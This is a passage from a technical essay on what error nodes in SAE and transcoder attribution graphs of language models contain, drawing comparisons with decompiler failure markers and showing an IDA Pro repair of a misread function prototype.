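*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of graph, in which an analyst can trace a path back through an error node. The graph is built with SAEs instead of transcoders, and every layer has one SAE each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. A 20-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B therefore has about 1,560 error nodes, three times as many as before.

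To find the nodes that matter, they compare pairs of prompts such as "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees". The first should continue with "has" and the second with "have". Their measure of the model's preference is

*m* = log *p*(have) − log *p*(has).

For each node, they estimate how much *m* would change if the model ran on the first prompt but that node took its value from the second. A node with a large effect carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. An error with the same value on both prompts has no estimated effect, however large it is, so the comparison removes much of the background error that makes ordinary error nodes hard to interpret.

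Marks and colleagues then average the effects over many pairs with the same sentence structure. The resulting error nodes apply to a task instead of one prompt, which makes them a little more like decompiler markers. When the texts don't share a structure, Marks and colleagues sum the effects over all tokens, so an error node no longer has a position in the text.

The edges are estimates of an effect. For an edge from an earlier node *u* to an error *ε*, the estimate is

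effect ≈ (∂*m*/∂*ε*) (∂*ε*/∂*u*) Δ*u*.

The first factor is how strongly the error affects the model's preference, and the second is how strongly the earlier node affects the error. Δ*u* is how much the earlier node differs between the two prompts. Suppose an error consists of only two numbers. Raising the first number by 1 raises *m* by 3, and raising the second number by 1 raises *m* by 1. A feature that is stronger by 1 on the plural prompt raises the first number by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.2. The edge is then 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.1.

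A real error vector has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and handling them separately would take one pass through the model for each. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) avoid this by first combining the numbers into one, weighting each by its effect on *m*, so that two backward passes are enough.

These edges show which earlier nodes affect an error and, through it, the answer, but not what the error represents. They are also less exact than the edges in an attribution graph, because they assume that effects grow in proportion to the change in a node, which is only roughly true.

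### Why residual-stream errors matter most

Marks and colleagues test a circuit by setting every node outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. They call the result faithfulness:

*F* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m*(nothing) is the model's preference when every node has its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than this baseline. For Gemma-2-2B, about 500 nodes account for most of the performance.

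Those 500 include error nodes. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely hurts performance, and adding more features doesn't compensate. Removing the errors in the attention and MLP outputs does much less harm. The 2024 figures for Pythia-70M suggest that the quality of the SAEs doesn't explain this difference. The loss in the last column measures how badly the model predicts text, and it rises when one SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activation.

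| SAE for | Variance missed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 8–17% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP output | 1–15% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 4–15% | 0.24–0.58 |

The residual-stream SAEs miss about the same share of the variance as the attention and MLP SAEs, but their errors do far more damage. This is probably because an attention or MLP output is only one addition to the stream, while the stream contains everything the model has calculated so far for that token.

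An error in an MLP output shows that this layer wrote something the features missed, while an error in the residual stream shows only that something they missed is present at this layer. That information could have been written ten layers earlier, and if no later layer removes it, it can appear in one error node after another. Residual-stream errors are therefore more important but less specific. Attribution graphs like those of Ameisen and colleagues contain only MLP errors, so findings about the damage that residual-stream errors cause don't directly apply to them.

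### Tracing the errors in one task

A team at the research programme AI Safety Camp studied these errors further in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*. They used Gemma-2-2B and prompts like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls", not the nearer noun "assistants".

They first found that the faithfulness score can become enormous when the model is unsure which verb is right, because its denominator is then close to zero. They therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the correct verb. The faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes then dropped from 0.83 to 0.53. Even this average was misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

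The team then looked at the error nodes on the last word of the prompt, "hate", in Marks and colleagues' published circuit diagram for this task. Before layer 17, the error nodes mostly affected other error nodes nearby. The strongest was at layer 17, and it had a large effect on a feature at layer 18 that seems to represent a plural subject. After layer 18, the error nodes had much less influence. The diagram shows only part of the mechanism, since Marks and colleagues limited it to 223 nodes, with a faithfulness of 0.21.

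One explanation is that the errors matter because they help compute the plural-subject feature. To test this, the team set the residual-stream errors on the last word to their average values in every layer except the final two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then kept the errors at their averages but restored some of the later features to their normal-run values. If this explanation were right, restoring the plural-subject feature alone should have restored faithfulness.

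Bringing faithfulness back to roughly 0.75 to 0.85 required restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19. Restoring features only at layers 16 and 17 had little effect, so the layers that matter match the diagram quite well, even though a single feature isn't enough.

The AI Safety Camp team also ablated the errors in eight consecutive layers at a time. Ablating layers 11 to 18 reduced faithfulness the most, to about 0.3. Narrower windows in the first ten layers left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1. When the team started at the first layer and gradually extended the window, faithfulness declined slowly, apart from a sharper drop at layer 18, and reached zero only when the window included late layers.

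So the important errors were concentrated in one region of the model, at one word. An analyst could ignore many of the error nodes and focus on what the model computes at the end of the relative clause, in the middle and later-middle layers.

### How far to trust that location

The team calls the results preliminary and partial, and warns about self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate, so the measured damage can be smaller than the part's normal contribution. Self-repair may partly explain why ablating early errors had a mild effect.

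The restoration experiment shows that the errors' effect mostly passes through the 25 features at layers 18 and 19, but it doesn't show what the errors contain. If the model needs those features to choose a verb, restoring them would repair almost any earlier damage, whether it came from the errors, other features, or the attention layers. The remaining gap of about 0.15 to 0.25 could come from other paths, and the team acknowledges that some might run through error nodes alone.

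It is also unclear what the errors at layers 11 to 15 contribute. According to the diagram, attention doesn't bring information about the subject to the last word until about layer 16. Yet the window from layers 11 to 18 did more damage than the one from layers 16 to 23, so the earlier errors seem to matter too. They may contain information about the clause's structure, or information about the subject may arrive earlier by a route that the diagram omits.

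The results also depend on how the errors are ablated. The team expected setting errors to zero to be more disruptive than setting them to their averages, because zero is further from what the model normally encounters. This was true in the window experiments. But in the restoration experiment, zeroed errors were easier to compensate for, and restoring the top 100 features at layers 16 to 19 brought faithfulness back to 1. The exact scores are therefore less certain than the general location of what is missing.

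An error node at layer 24 had the opposite effect to the rest. Replacing its value with the one from the other prompt made the model less likely to switch to the matching verb. The team suspects that errors in the last two layers play a different role, which their explanation doesn't cover.

### One feature spread over many layers

The AI Safety Camp team suggests that the errors may result from cross-layer superposition. In ordinary superposition, several features share the same neurons. Cross-layer superposition also spreads a feature over several layers, each of which contributes part of it. An SAE that reads only one layer may not detect the feature until all the parts are present.

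Suppose a model represents a plural subject as the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), and layers 15 to 18 each write one of the four numbers. The SAE at every layer has a feature that activates when the numbers sum to more than 3.

| After layer | Residual stream | Total | Feature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | Inactive | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 16 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | Inactive | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
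| 17 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | Inactive | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| 18 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | Active | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The errors grow until layer 17 and then disappear, which resembles the pattern in Gemma. No feature is missing from the dictionary, and no single layer causes the errors. An analyst who looked for the problem where the error is largest would choose layer 17, although that layer did only a quarter of the computation.

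A simpler possibility, which would produce much the same pattern, is that the SAEs failed to learn an ordinary feature. This feature would be present from layer 11 to layer 17, and the model would use it at layer 18 to compute the plural-subject feature. The team finds it strange that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss a feature needed for something as common as verb agreement, but SAEs trained in the same way could easily all miss the same feature. The team also considers whether the errors contain older, redundant versions of a mechanism that the model still partly uses.

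The team hoped to settle the question with crosscoders (dictionaries whose features can span several layers) but couldn't train them well enough. The co-authors don't fully agree on the cross-layer explanation, so it is best regarded as a reasonable guess.

Cross-layer transcoders should help with such features, since each feature can write to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues find that some of their features write mainly to one layer or a few, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most are somewhere in between. If the dictionary lacks a feature that should have written to layers 11 to 18, part of its missing contribution may appear in each of eight error nodes. Each of those nodes may also contain parts of many other missing features.

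### When the graph points to the last missing step

Errors can also be misleading when one missing step leads to another. Suppose the MLP at layer 11 writes a vector that the transcoder misses. The MLP at layer 14 uses it to calculate a second vector, which the transcoder misses too. A feature at layer 18 responds to the second vector but not to the first.

The attribution graph then has a strong edge from the error at layer 14 to the feature at layer 18. The error at layer 11 has no edge to that feature, because the feature doesn't respond to it directly, and no edge to the error at layer 14, because error nodes have no incoming edges. If nothing else responds to the layer 11 error, its influence on the output is zero and pruning removes it. The analyst would then see the error at layer 14 but not the one at layer 11, where the problem started.

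A sparse feature circuit would include the edge between the two errors. The diagram for Gemma suggests that such edges can matter, since the earlier errors mostly affected other errors. But some of those edges may only represent the same information staying in the residual stream from one layer to the next. An attribution graph handles that case better, because its edge goes directly from the layer that wrote the information to the feature that reads it.

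An error node's location is most reliable when only one step is missing. Ameisen and colleagues describe "chain-breaking" in graphs with per-layer transcoders. These graphs often contain chains of similar features, like the seven Copenhagen features described earlier, and if the dictionary lacks one of them, the analyst can't trace the path any further back. The error node is then exactly where the gap is, and the features on either side give a good idea of what belongs there. If features for Copenhagen are active at layers 6, 7 and 9, the error at layer 8 probably contains something about Copenhagen.

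### Whether errors can be blamed one at a time

Ranking error nodes assumes that each one's contribution can be judged separately. *ReSAE* (2026) proposes a way to check a related assumption for whole layers. It measures how much the model's loss rises when SAE reconstructions replace the activations at several layers together, then subtracts the rises from replacing each layer alone. The paper calls the difference overinteraction. If replacing one layer raises the loss by 0.2, replacing another raises it by 0.3, and replacing both raises it by 0.9, the overinteraction is 0.4, and there is no obvious way to divide that amount between the two layers.

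The paper also distinguishes two versions of the replacement. In the first, every SAE receives the activation from an unmodified run, as in a local replacement model. In the second, errors build up from layer to layer, as in an ordinary replacement model. An attribution graph corresponds to the first version, so its error nodes don't show how the missing parts would affect one another in the second.

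Results from the AI Safety Camp team suggest that interactions between error nodes may be important. For single error nodes in the residual stream, the team's quick estimates of importance agreed almost perfectly with the measured effects. Yet ablating eight layers of errors together did more damage than ablating features with a higher total estimated importance. The team considers this comparison too noisy to be strong evidence. If it holds up, though, an analyst could correctly estimate the effect of each error node and still underestimate the combined effect of several.

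## Does an error node hold the model's computation or an artefact of the dictionary?

An error node probably holds both some of the model's computation and some artefacts of the dictionary, and no current method can measure the proportions in a particular node. The error may include features that the dictionary never learned and structure that a short list of features can't express, both of which belong to the model. It may also include the dictionary's own mistakes, which contain no missing computation for an analyst to find.

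Inline assembly doesn't have this problem, because the instruction `mtsprg0` is in the firmware whether or not anyone decompiles it. An error node made up of the dictionary's mistakes is more like an extra line that a decompiler adds to undo an error in the line before. Casts are a closer match for error nodes, because some reflect the program and others reflect only the decompiler's wrong assumptions.

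### One error, several possible causes

Suppose an MLP's true output is (4, 2) and the transcoder's estimate is (4, 0), so the error is (0, 2). The same numbers could arise in two ways. The output may be the sum of two features, (4, 0) and (0, 2), with the second missing from the dictionary. Or it may be a single feature in the direction (2, 1), which the dictionary has learned slightly wrongly as (1, 0), so no feature is missing and the error only corrects the direction.

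Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a model of SAE errors with three parts:

error = features not learned + dense part + introduced error

The dense part is whatever a small number of directions can't capture, such as random noise. The introduced error is the difference between the SAE's learned features at their true strengths and the SAE's approximation of them.

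Introduced error can arise even if every direction in the dictionary is correct. A proof in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers one active feature and shows that other features pointing partly the same way respond to it too. For example, take two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have an overlap of 0.6. If the activation is (1, 0), only the first feature is really present. An encoder that measures the overlap with each direction nevertheless gives the features strengths of 1 and 0.6. The reconstruction is

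(1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.36, 0.48),

and the error is (−0.36, −0.48). A threshold of 0.7 would remove this error, but it would also hide the second feature whenever that feature really had a strength of 0.6.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tested whether simple formulas could predict SAE errors. They used SAEs for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted the formulas to 150,000 of these and measured their accuracy on the rest.

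The first formula predicts the whole error vector from the true activation *x*:

*e* ≈ *Bx*

Here *B* is a matrix fitted to the data. The second formula predicts only the squared length of the error, as a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*. Depending on the SAE, the first formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector. The second explained 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length, and its predictions were worst in the first and last few layers. The paper's summary gives the figures as about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm, or length.

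A missing feature is easy to predict in this way if its direction hardly overlaps with the others. In the example where the dictionary lacks (0, 2), a matrix that keeps the second number of *x* and sets the first to zero gives the exact error. Mistakes that depend on which features cross a threshold are harder to predict, because a small change in *x* can switch a feature on or off. The linear part of the error might therefore come from missing features, and the nonlinear part from the dictionary's own mistakes.

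However, an SAE that makes every activation 10% too small has an error of 0.1*x*, which is perfectly linear in *x* even if no feature is missing. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% too short, so Engels and colleagues checked whether *B* was only predicting this shrinkage. If it was, the cosine similarity between the predicted error and *x* would be near 1. They found about 0.5, so shrinkage explains only part of the result.

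The example with two overlapping features also counts against this reading. As long as both features respond, the error is an exact linear function of the activation, even though the dictionary has both features and the right directions. Engels and colleagues acknowledge the general issue. Their interpretation assumes that introduced error can't be predicted linearly at all, and if some of it can, they underestimate the amount of introduced error.

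### Larger dictionaries and the same difficult text

For Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that they could predict a larger SAE's error at each token well by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by a single number. The prediction became less accurate as the difference in size grew, but it remained good. So although a larger dictionary should learn more features, an analyst who builds one to remove a large error will often find a somewhat smaller error on the same token.

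In the middle layers, with the number of active features held about constant, enlarging the dictionary shrank the linear part of the error but left the nonlinear part roughly the same size. For example, a small SAE might leave 24% of the variance unexplained, split equally between the two parts, and a larger one might leave 18%, with 12% nonlinear and 6% linear. The linearly predictable share of the error would then fall from a half to a third, even though the nonlinear part hadn't grown.

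This is the best evidence that the linear part contains missing features. The additional features that a larger SAE learns must have been in the smaller SAE's error, and only the linear part of that error shrinks. But this doesn't show that the linear part consists entirely of such features. When Engels and colleagues extended the trend to much larger SAEs, some linear error remained at any size. This remainder could be a dense part of the activation that no sparse dictionary would learn.

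### What the nonlinear part might be

Engels and colleagues use the length of a vector as another test of what it contains. Suppose an activation is made of two features at right angles, one with a strength of 2 whenever it is active and the other with a strength of 3. Multiplying the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 3, then adding, gives the exact squared length, which is 4 for (2, 0), 9 for (0, 3) and 13 for (2, 3). A similar formula works approximately for many features if they overlap little and are seldom active together.

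The formula was almost perfect for true activations but noticeably less accurate for the nonlinear part of the error, which suggests that this part contains fewer ordinary features. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part also did slightly worse than those trained on the linear part, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained compared with 54%.

The nonlinear part of the error still affects the model's performance. Engels and colleagues replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, added back one part of the error at a time, and measured how much of the lost performance each part restored. The amount was roughly proportional to the part's size, though perhaps slightly higher than expected for the linear part. This result fits both readings, because correcting a harmful mistake in the SAE's reconstruction should improve performance as much as restoring a missing feature.

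An earlier version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposed in its main text that "introduced error" made up most of the nonlinear part. The version published in April 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* moves the model of introduced error to an appendix, which readers don't need to follow the experiments. Its main text makes the weaker claim that the nonlinear part has a smaller proportion of features not yet learned. One listing of the abstract still refers to "introduced error", so readers can easily come away with the stronger claim.

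The appendix supports the stronger claim with a synthetic test. Engels and colleagues treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were true activations, since they knew exactly which features these contained. They then hid some features from the SAE, and added random noise to the activations to imitate the dense part and to the SAE's output to imitate introduced error. The estimates correlated with the two kinds of noise at 0.98 and 0.90.

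This test is rather easy because random noise in the output is unpredictable from the activation by design, whereas an SAE's real mistakes depend on its input. Engels and colleagues got a less favourable result when they built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space and removed some features without adding any noise. The nonlinear part, which the linear formula couldn't explain, should have stayed constant, but it changed with the number of missing features. With so many random directions, a single matrix probably can't separate the missing features from the rest. Missing features can therefore appear in the nonlinear part too, so neither part has a definite meaning.

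### Two attempts to reduce it

If the nonlinear part is mostly due to the SAE assigning the wrong strengths to its features, a better way of assigning them should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that selects the same number of features step by step for each activation. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed.

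This result counts against the simplest version of the introduced-error explanation, in which the directions are right and the encoder uses them badly. It doesn't rule out versions in which the directions are slightly wrong, or in which the limit on active features forces the SAE to approximate several weak features with one. Gradient pursuit also doesn't always find the best selection of features.

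The second remedy uses SAEs from earlier parts of the model. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the residual-stream error after a layer from the SAE reconstructions of the previous residual stream and of the layer's attention and MLP outputs. This explained up to about 10% of the total error and reduced the nonlinear part more than gradient pursuit did.

Some of the error must therefore reflect information that other SAEs had already captured. Circuit analysts could in principle draw edges from known features to that part of an error node. But about 90% of the error remains unpredicted, and a linear prediction doesn't prove that the earlier features caused the part it predicts.

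### The claim that SAE errors are pathological

Researchers also debate how much harm these errors do relative to their size. In March 2024, the researcher Wes Gurnee called them "pathological" after comparing SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random vectors at the same distance from the true activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities about 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by KL divergence. Shrinkage wasn't the reason, because rescaling the true activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect.

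The random vectors may have been too harmless for a fair comparison. They were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose, for illustration, that the later layers of GPT-2 small respond to changes in only a quarter of the activations' 768 dimensions. A random change would then have, on average, a quarter of its squared length in those dimensions, while an SAE error made of feature directions might have nearly all of it there. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared length in those dimensions, so the SAE error would raise it about four times as much as a random change of the same length, without being abnormal.

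Later work therefore looked for a more realistic baseline. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) used random vectors with the same averages and correlations as real activations. They found that random directions without these matched statistics affected the model much less. But each of their changes moved the original activation *x* towards another vector *r*, in the direction *r* − *x*, so every change also removed some of *x*.

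Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by using the difference between two other vectors, *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>, which were either real activations from other texts or realistic random ones. They first confirmed Gurnee's result on about two million tokens. With the new baselines, the gap mostly closed. At layer 6, SAE errors and realistic random changes had nearly the same effect, but results varied considerably between layers.

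Engels and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the effect disappears with a better baseline. This slightly overstates the result, because Lee and Heimersheim say questions remain about differences between layers. They also rely mainly on averages, which can hide individual tokens with very harmful errors. Gurnee had found that some reconstructions did about as much damage as random changes and others did far more.

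An ordinary error, with the same effect as the difference between two real activations, is still a substantial change because that difference contains real features in unsuitable places. The comparison also can't separate missing features from error introduced by the dictionary. Leaving out a feature changes the activation along that feature's direction, and giving a learned feature the wrong strength changes it along the learned feature's direction. Both should do more damage than a change in a random direction.

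A dictionary's errors also depend on how it was trained. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions. These often have large reconstruction errors but a low KL divergence, so their errors must lie mostly in directions to which the model is insensitive. With such a dictionary, the length of an error vector would be an even poorer guide to its importance.

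Some evidence also suggests that activations have structure that a list of features doesn't capture. Heimersheim and Mendel found that real activations in GPT-2 are surrounded by plateaus, regions where small changes hardly affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE features lack these plateaus, even when they imitate some of the statistical and geometric properties of real ones. The artificial activations may lack something that no sparse dictionary can express. Or they may break a rule about which features occur together, in which case the dictionary may be adequate and the problem may be how the activations were built.

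### An experiment that could separate the two

The most direct experiment would test whether a particular piece of information survives in the reconstruction. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared reconstruction error doesn't directly measure this. It tests whether a linear readout retrained on the reconstructions can still recover a target. Retraining matters because the information may still be present in a changed form.

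Suppose a researcher trains a readout on true activations to tell whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. These are invented results for two possible dictionaries:

| Readout | Feature missing | Feature distorted |
|---|---|---|
| True activations | 95% | 95% |
| Reconstructions, same readout | 70% | 70% |
| Reconstructions, refitted readout | 71% | 94% |

In both cases the original readout performs badly on the reconstructions. For the first dictionary, refitting the readout barely helps, so the information is no longer available to a linear readout. For the second, refitting almost completely restores accuracy, so the information is still there, but the dictionary has moved or rescaled it.

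The model may not use everything that a readout can detect, so the researcher would also need to intervene, for example by adding back only the part of the error that lies along the readout's direction and checking whether the model's choice of verb recovers. Adding changes of the same length from a realistic baseline, like those of Lee and Heimersheim, would show whether the recovery is specific to that direction.

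The errors that AI Safety Camp studied in Gemma would be good to test, because the team already knows roughly which layers matter for verb agreement. The linear and nonlinear parts could also be restored separately. If only the nonlinear part helped, the errors might be keeping activations within the range that later layers normally receive. But they evidently also carry some information about the prompt, since swapping in error values from the other prompt usually moved the model towards the other verb.

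The main limitation of a readout is that it needs a known target. It can show that a dictionary has lost whether the subject is singular or plural, but it can't identify a concept that nobody has thought to test. A linear readout could also miss information encoded nonlinearly, or succeed by using a related clue instead of the target itself.

A small error doesn't prove that the dictionary is good either. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows mathematically that an SAE can match the activations without recovering the true features, unless very few of those features are active at once. *A is for Absorption* describes a related fault, in which a general feature such as "maths" can fail to activate on text about algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature has absorbed its role. If the "algebra" feature also adds the "maths" direction to the reconstruction, the reconstruction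 can be accurate even though the explanation is distorted. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity doesn't seem to fix this.

### Do these findings apply to transcoders?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from SAEs on the residual stream, whereas the error nodes in attribution graphs come from transcoders on MLPs. No published test seems to divide transcoder errors into linear and nonlinear parts, as Engels and colleagues did for SAE errors. Some of the same causes should apply, because transcoders also use sparse features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) finds that transcoders can show feature absorption as much as SAEs do.

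But the linear test would mean something different for a transcoder, because a researcher could try to predict the transcoder's error from either the MLP's input or output. If the output predicts the error, the transcoder might be missing output features, as with an SAE. If the input predicts it, the transcoder may have failed to reproduce a linear step that the MLP applies to every input.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* provides indirect evidence for such a step. It adds a skip connection, a learned matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to the transcoder's output. This lowers the reconstruction error, so part of an ordinary transcoder's error is probably a linear function of the input. The paper suggests that without the connection, features have to approximate that function redundantly. An analyst who searched this part of an error node for a missing concept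 might find only a general transformation that applies to every token.

An error node's content also depends partly on convention. Mazur and colleagues keep the transcoder's constant bias out of the error nodes, but they note that including it would be mathematically equivalent. Two researchers using the same transcoder could therefore draw error nodes of different sizes.

The closest evidence on harmfulness comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which compares transcoders with a much simpler method that makes an MLP sparse by keeping only the most strongly active neurons at each token. Some versions of this method then correct the result with learned linear transformations. Transcoders had much smaller reconstruction errors than the uncorrected version, and errors in the same range as the corrected ones. But models built from transcoders had substantially higher KL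 divergence than any of the neuron-based versions.

In the uncorrected version, the error is the sum of what the dropped neurons would have written, so all of it belongs to the original model, as untranslated instructions belong to the original program. A transcoder's error can also contain mistakes the transcoder introduced, and transcoders did more damage with a smaller error. Those mistakes could explain the extra damage, but other explanations are possible. Dropping the least active neurons may remove mostly unimportant information, while a transcoder may miss rare features that matter a great deal. Mistakes in one layer also affect the next when all the MLPs are replaced together, which doesn't happen in a local replacement model.

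## What can an analyst do on finding a marker?

When a decompiler reports a failure, the analyst can often find the wrong assumption in the assembly, correct it with a few keystrokes and decompile again. An error node has no equivalent setting to correct, but the analyst can check how much the error matters, try a prompt that the dictionary handles better, or train a new dictionary, which takes far more compute.

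### One repair from start to finish

The message `804D5DD: call analysis failed` appeared earlier as an example of a marker whose cause is in another function. Hex-Rays begins the repair at the reported address. The disassembly there, slightly shortened, reads:

```
804D5CD  push  [ebp+var_10]
804D5D0  push  offset sub_804D6E8
804D5D5  push  [ebp+var_28]
804D5D8  push  offset sub_804CF24    ; oset
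804D5DD  call  sub_8058FF0
...
804D5EC  add   esp, 10h
```

The code pushes four values of four bytes each. After the call, it adds 16 (10 in hexadecimal) to the stack pointer, which removes exactly those four values. The caller therefore almost certainly passes four arguments. The comment `oset` suggests that IDA expects something else, so the analyst opens the called function and looks at its header:

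```
int __cdecl sub_8058FF0(sigset_t oset)
oset = sigset_t ptr -38h
```

According to this prototype, the function takes one argument, a `sigset_t`, which is a Unix record that holds a set of signals. The second line puts the record 56 bytes below the frame's reference point, where local variables belong. Arguments belong above that point, so the prototype must be wrong.

The analyst puts the cursor on the function's name, presses Y to edit the type, Del to clear it, and Enter. The decompiler then works out the arguments for itself, and the caller decompiles with this line:

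```
sub_8058FF0(sub_804CF24, v23, sub_804D6E8, a1);
```

The error message is gone, and the four arguments match the four pushes, with the last value pushed as the first argument. If the decompiler still infers the wrong prototype, the analyst can enter one based on the assembly.

The called function has its own error, "function frame is wrong", which Hex-Rays' *Igor's Tip of the Week #151* explains. A `sigset_t` is 128 bytes long, so one that starts 56 bytes below the reference point extends 72 bytes above it, covering the space reserved for the saved registers and the return address. IDA's stack layout has special entries for these, and the `sigset_t` overwrote them. Moving variables doesn't restore the entries, so the analyst deletes the function and recreates it, which makes IDA rebuild the layout from the instructions.

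The header lists several places that call this function, and clearing the prototype corrects the pseudo-code at all of them.

### Stack values, boundaries and repairs that only look right

For stack errors, Hex-Rays recommends displaying IDA's running total beside each instruction and looking for unusual changes. A four-byte push should change the total by four, both ends of a jump should have the same total, and the total should be zero when the function starts and returns. In the two earlier Notepad examples, the analyst enters the number of bytes the misread call actually removes, 0 in the first and 12 in the second. Entering the number at the call fixes only that call, while changing the called function's "purged bytes" value fixes every call to it. For indirect calls, the local correction is often the only option.

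For boundary errors, Hex-Rays advises checking that the function ends with a return, a jump to the start of another function, or a call to a function marked as non-returning.

The user can do nothing about some errors, such as "too complex function". Whether the user can fix "stack frame is too big" depends on the cause. Hex-Rays' *Igor's Tip of the Week #147* says that if the frame really is huge, the analyst will probably have to work from the disassembly. But the frame may only seem huge because someone pressed the wrong key, or because the program's author added junk code to hinder decompilation.

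A marker can disappear even if the repair was wrong. In the example from the Hex-Rays manual, `f1` and `f2` need four arguments between them, but the code pushes only three. Changing either `f1` to take two arguments or `f2` to take none removes the conflict. At most one of these repairs can be right, and a wrong one would replace the marker with a silent error and spread it to every other caller of the function. The analyst can usually tell how many arguments `f1` takes from its return instruction, because a function that removes its own arguments from the stack does so there. For instance, `retn 0Ch` removes 12 bytes, or three arguments.

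### When reverse engineers turn to the assembly

For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience, who shared their screens and recreated a recent analysis. The engineers typically began with an overview of the program, scanned the most promising parts, and then tested specific hypotheses.

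Eight of the 16 participants worked out variable types from the instructions the compiler had chosen. An analyst who suspects an opaque cast would do much the same, although the study doesn't report that casts prompted anyone to do so. Thirteen ran the program to test a hypothesis, twelve of them in a debugger, so most participants made their final check by observing the program's behaviour rather than by reading the pseudo-code or assembly more closely.

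One participant wanted to know whether a program could read a variable before it was written. He followed each route through a function, ruled out the ones that wrote to the variable, and found that the program would exit after the others. This reasoning depends on seeing every route. If Ghidra had failed to resolve a jump and left out the code it led to, an analyst reading only the pseudo-code could have reached the same conclusion while missing a route that read the variable too early. For a question like this, unresolved jumps are worth repairing first.

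The study describes a range of behaviours but doesn't measure how common they are. Votipka and colleagues note that participants may not have mentioned everything they do. The interviews ended in January 2019, shortly before Ghidra's public release gave many more people a free decompiler.

Larger studies have examined other questions. *Decomperson* collected more than 35,000 code submissions from over 150 people in a security competition who were attempting perfect decompilation, which means producing source code that compiles to the same machine code as the original. Because they wrote the code by hand, the data show little about how people treat a decompiler's warnings. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) reviews research on usability, including a study of 1,590 online discussion threads involving 688 users. That study found that Ghidra's decompiler was a central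 topic, but the review notes that the study relied on public discussion and did not evaluate decompiled code directly.

No published study seems to measure how often analysts notice a warning, or whether they respond to it correctly. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same functions, hide the warnings from one group, and compare how often each group opens the assembly and how many errors it finds.

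### Checking an error node

The quickest check on an error node is to ablate it, which takes one extra run of the model. The analyst replaces the MLP's output at one layer and token with the transcoder's estimate, then lets the rest of the model run normally. If the answer hardly changes, either the missing part had little effect or other parts of the model compensated for its loss. If the answer changes a lot, the features omit or distort something important there, but the analyst still doesn't know what it is.

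A related prompt may provide a clue. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use related prompts to work out what features do in Gemma-2-2B. One feature probably promotes the word "capital". On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it was most active on "is", which on its own might suggest that it recognises that word. But on several related prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", each time just before "capital".

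They apply this method only to features, but something similar could help with errors. For the scrambled macro request, the analyst could correct the spelling and build a new graph. If a feature for stealing passwords now appears where the original graph had a large error, the error may contain the same information. To test this, the analyst could return to the scrambled prompt, replace the error with that feature's vector, and see whether the model still refuses. Without such a test, the new graph explains only the model's response to the corrected prompt, and the model may have refused the scrambled one for another reason.

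An analyst can also discard the graph. Reverse engineers who give up on pseudo-code can still read the disassembly, but an analyst who gives up on a graph has only unlabelled activations and experiments on the model's behaviour. Discarding graphs biases what researchers learn, because the remaining prompts are the ones the dictionary represents well.

### Training a better dictionary

A larger dictionary should reduce the error but probably won't remove it. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs tend to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

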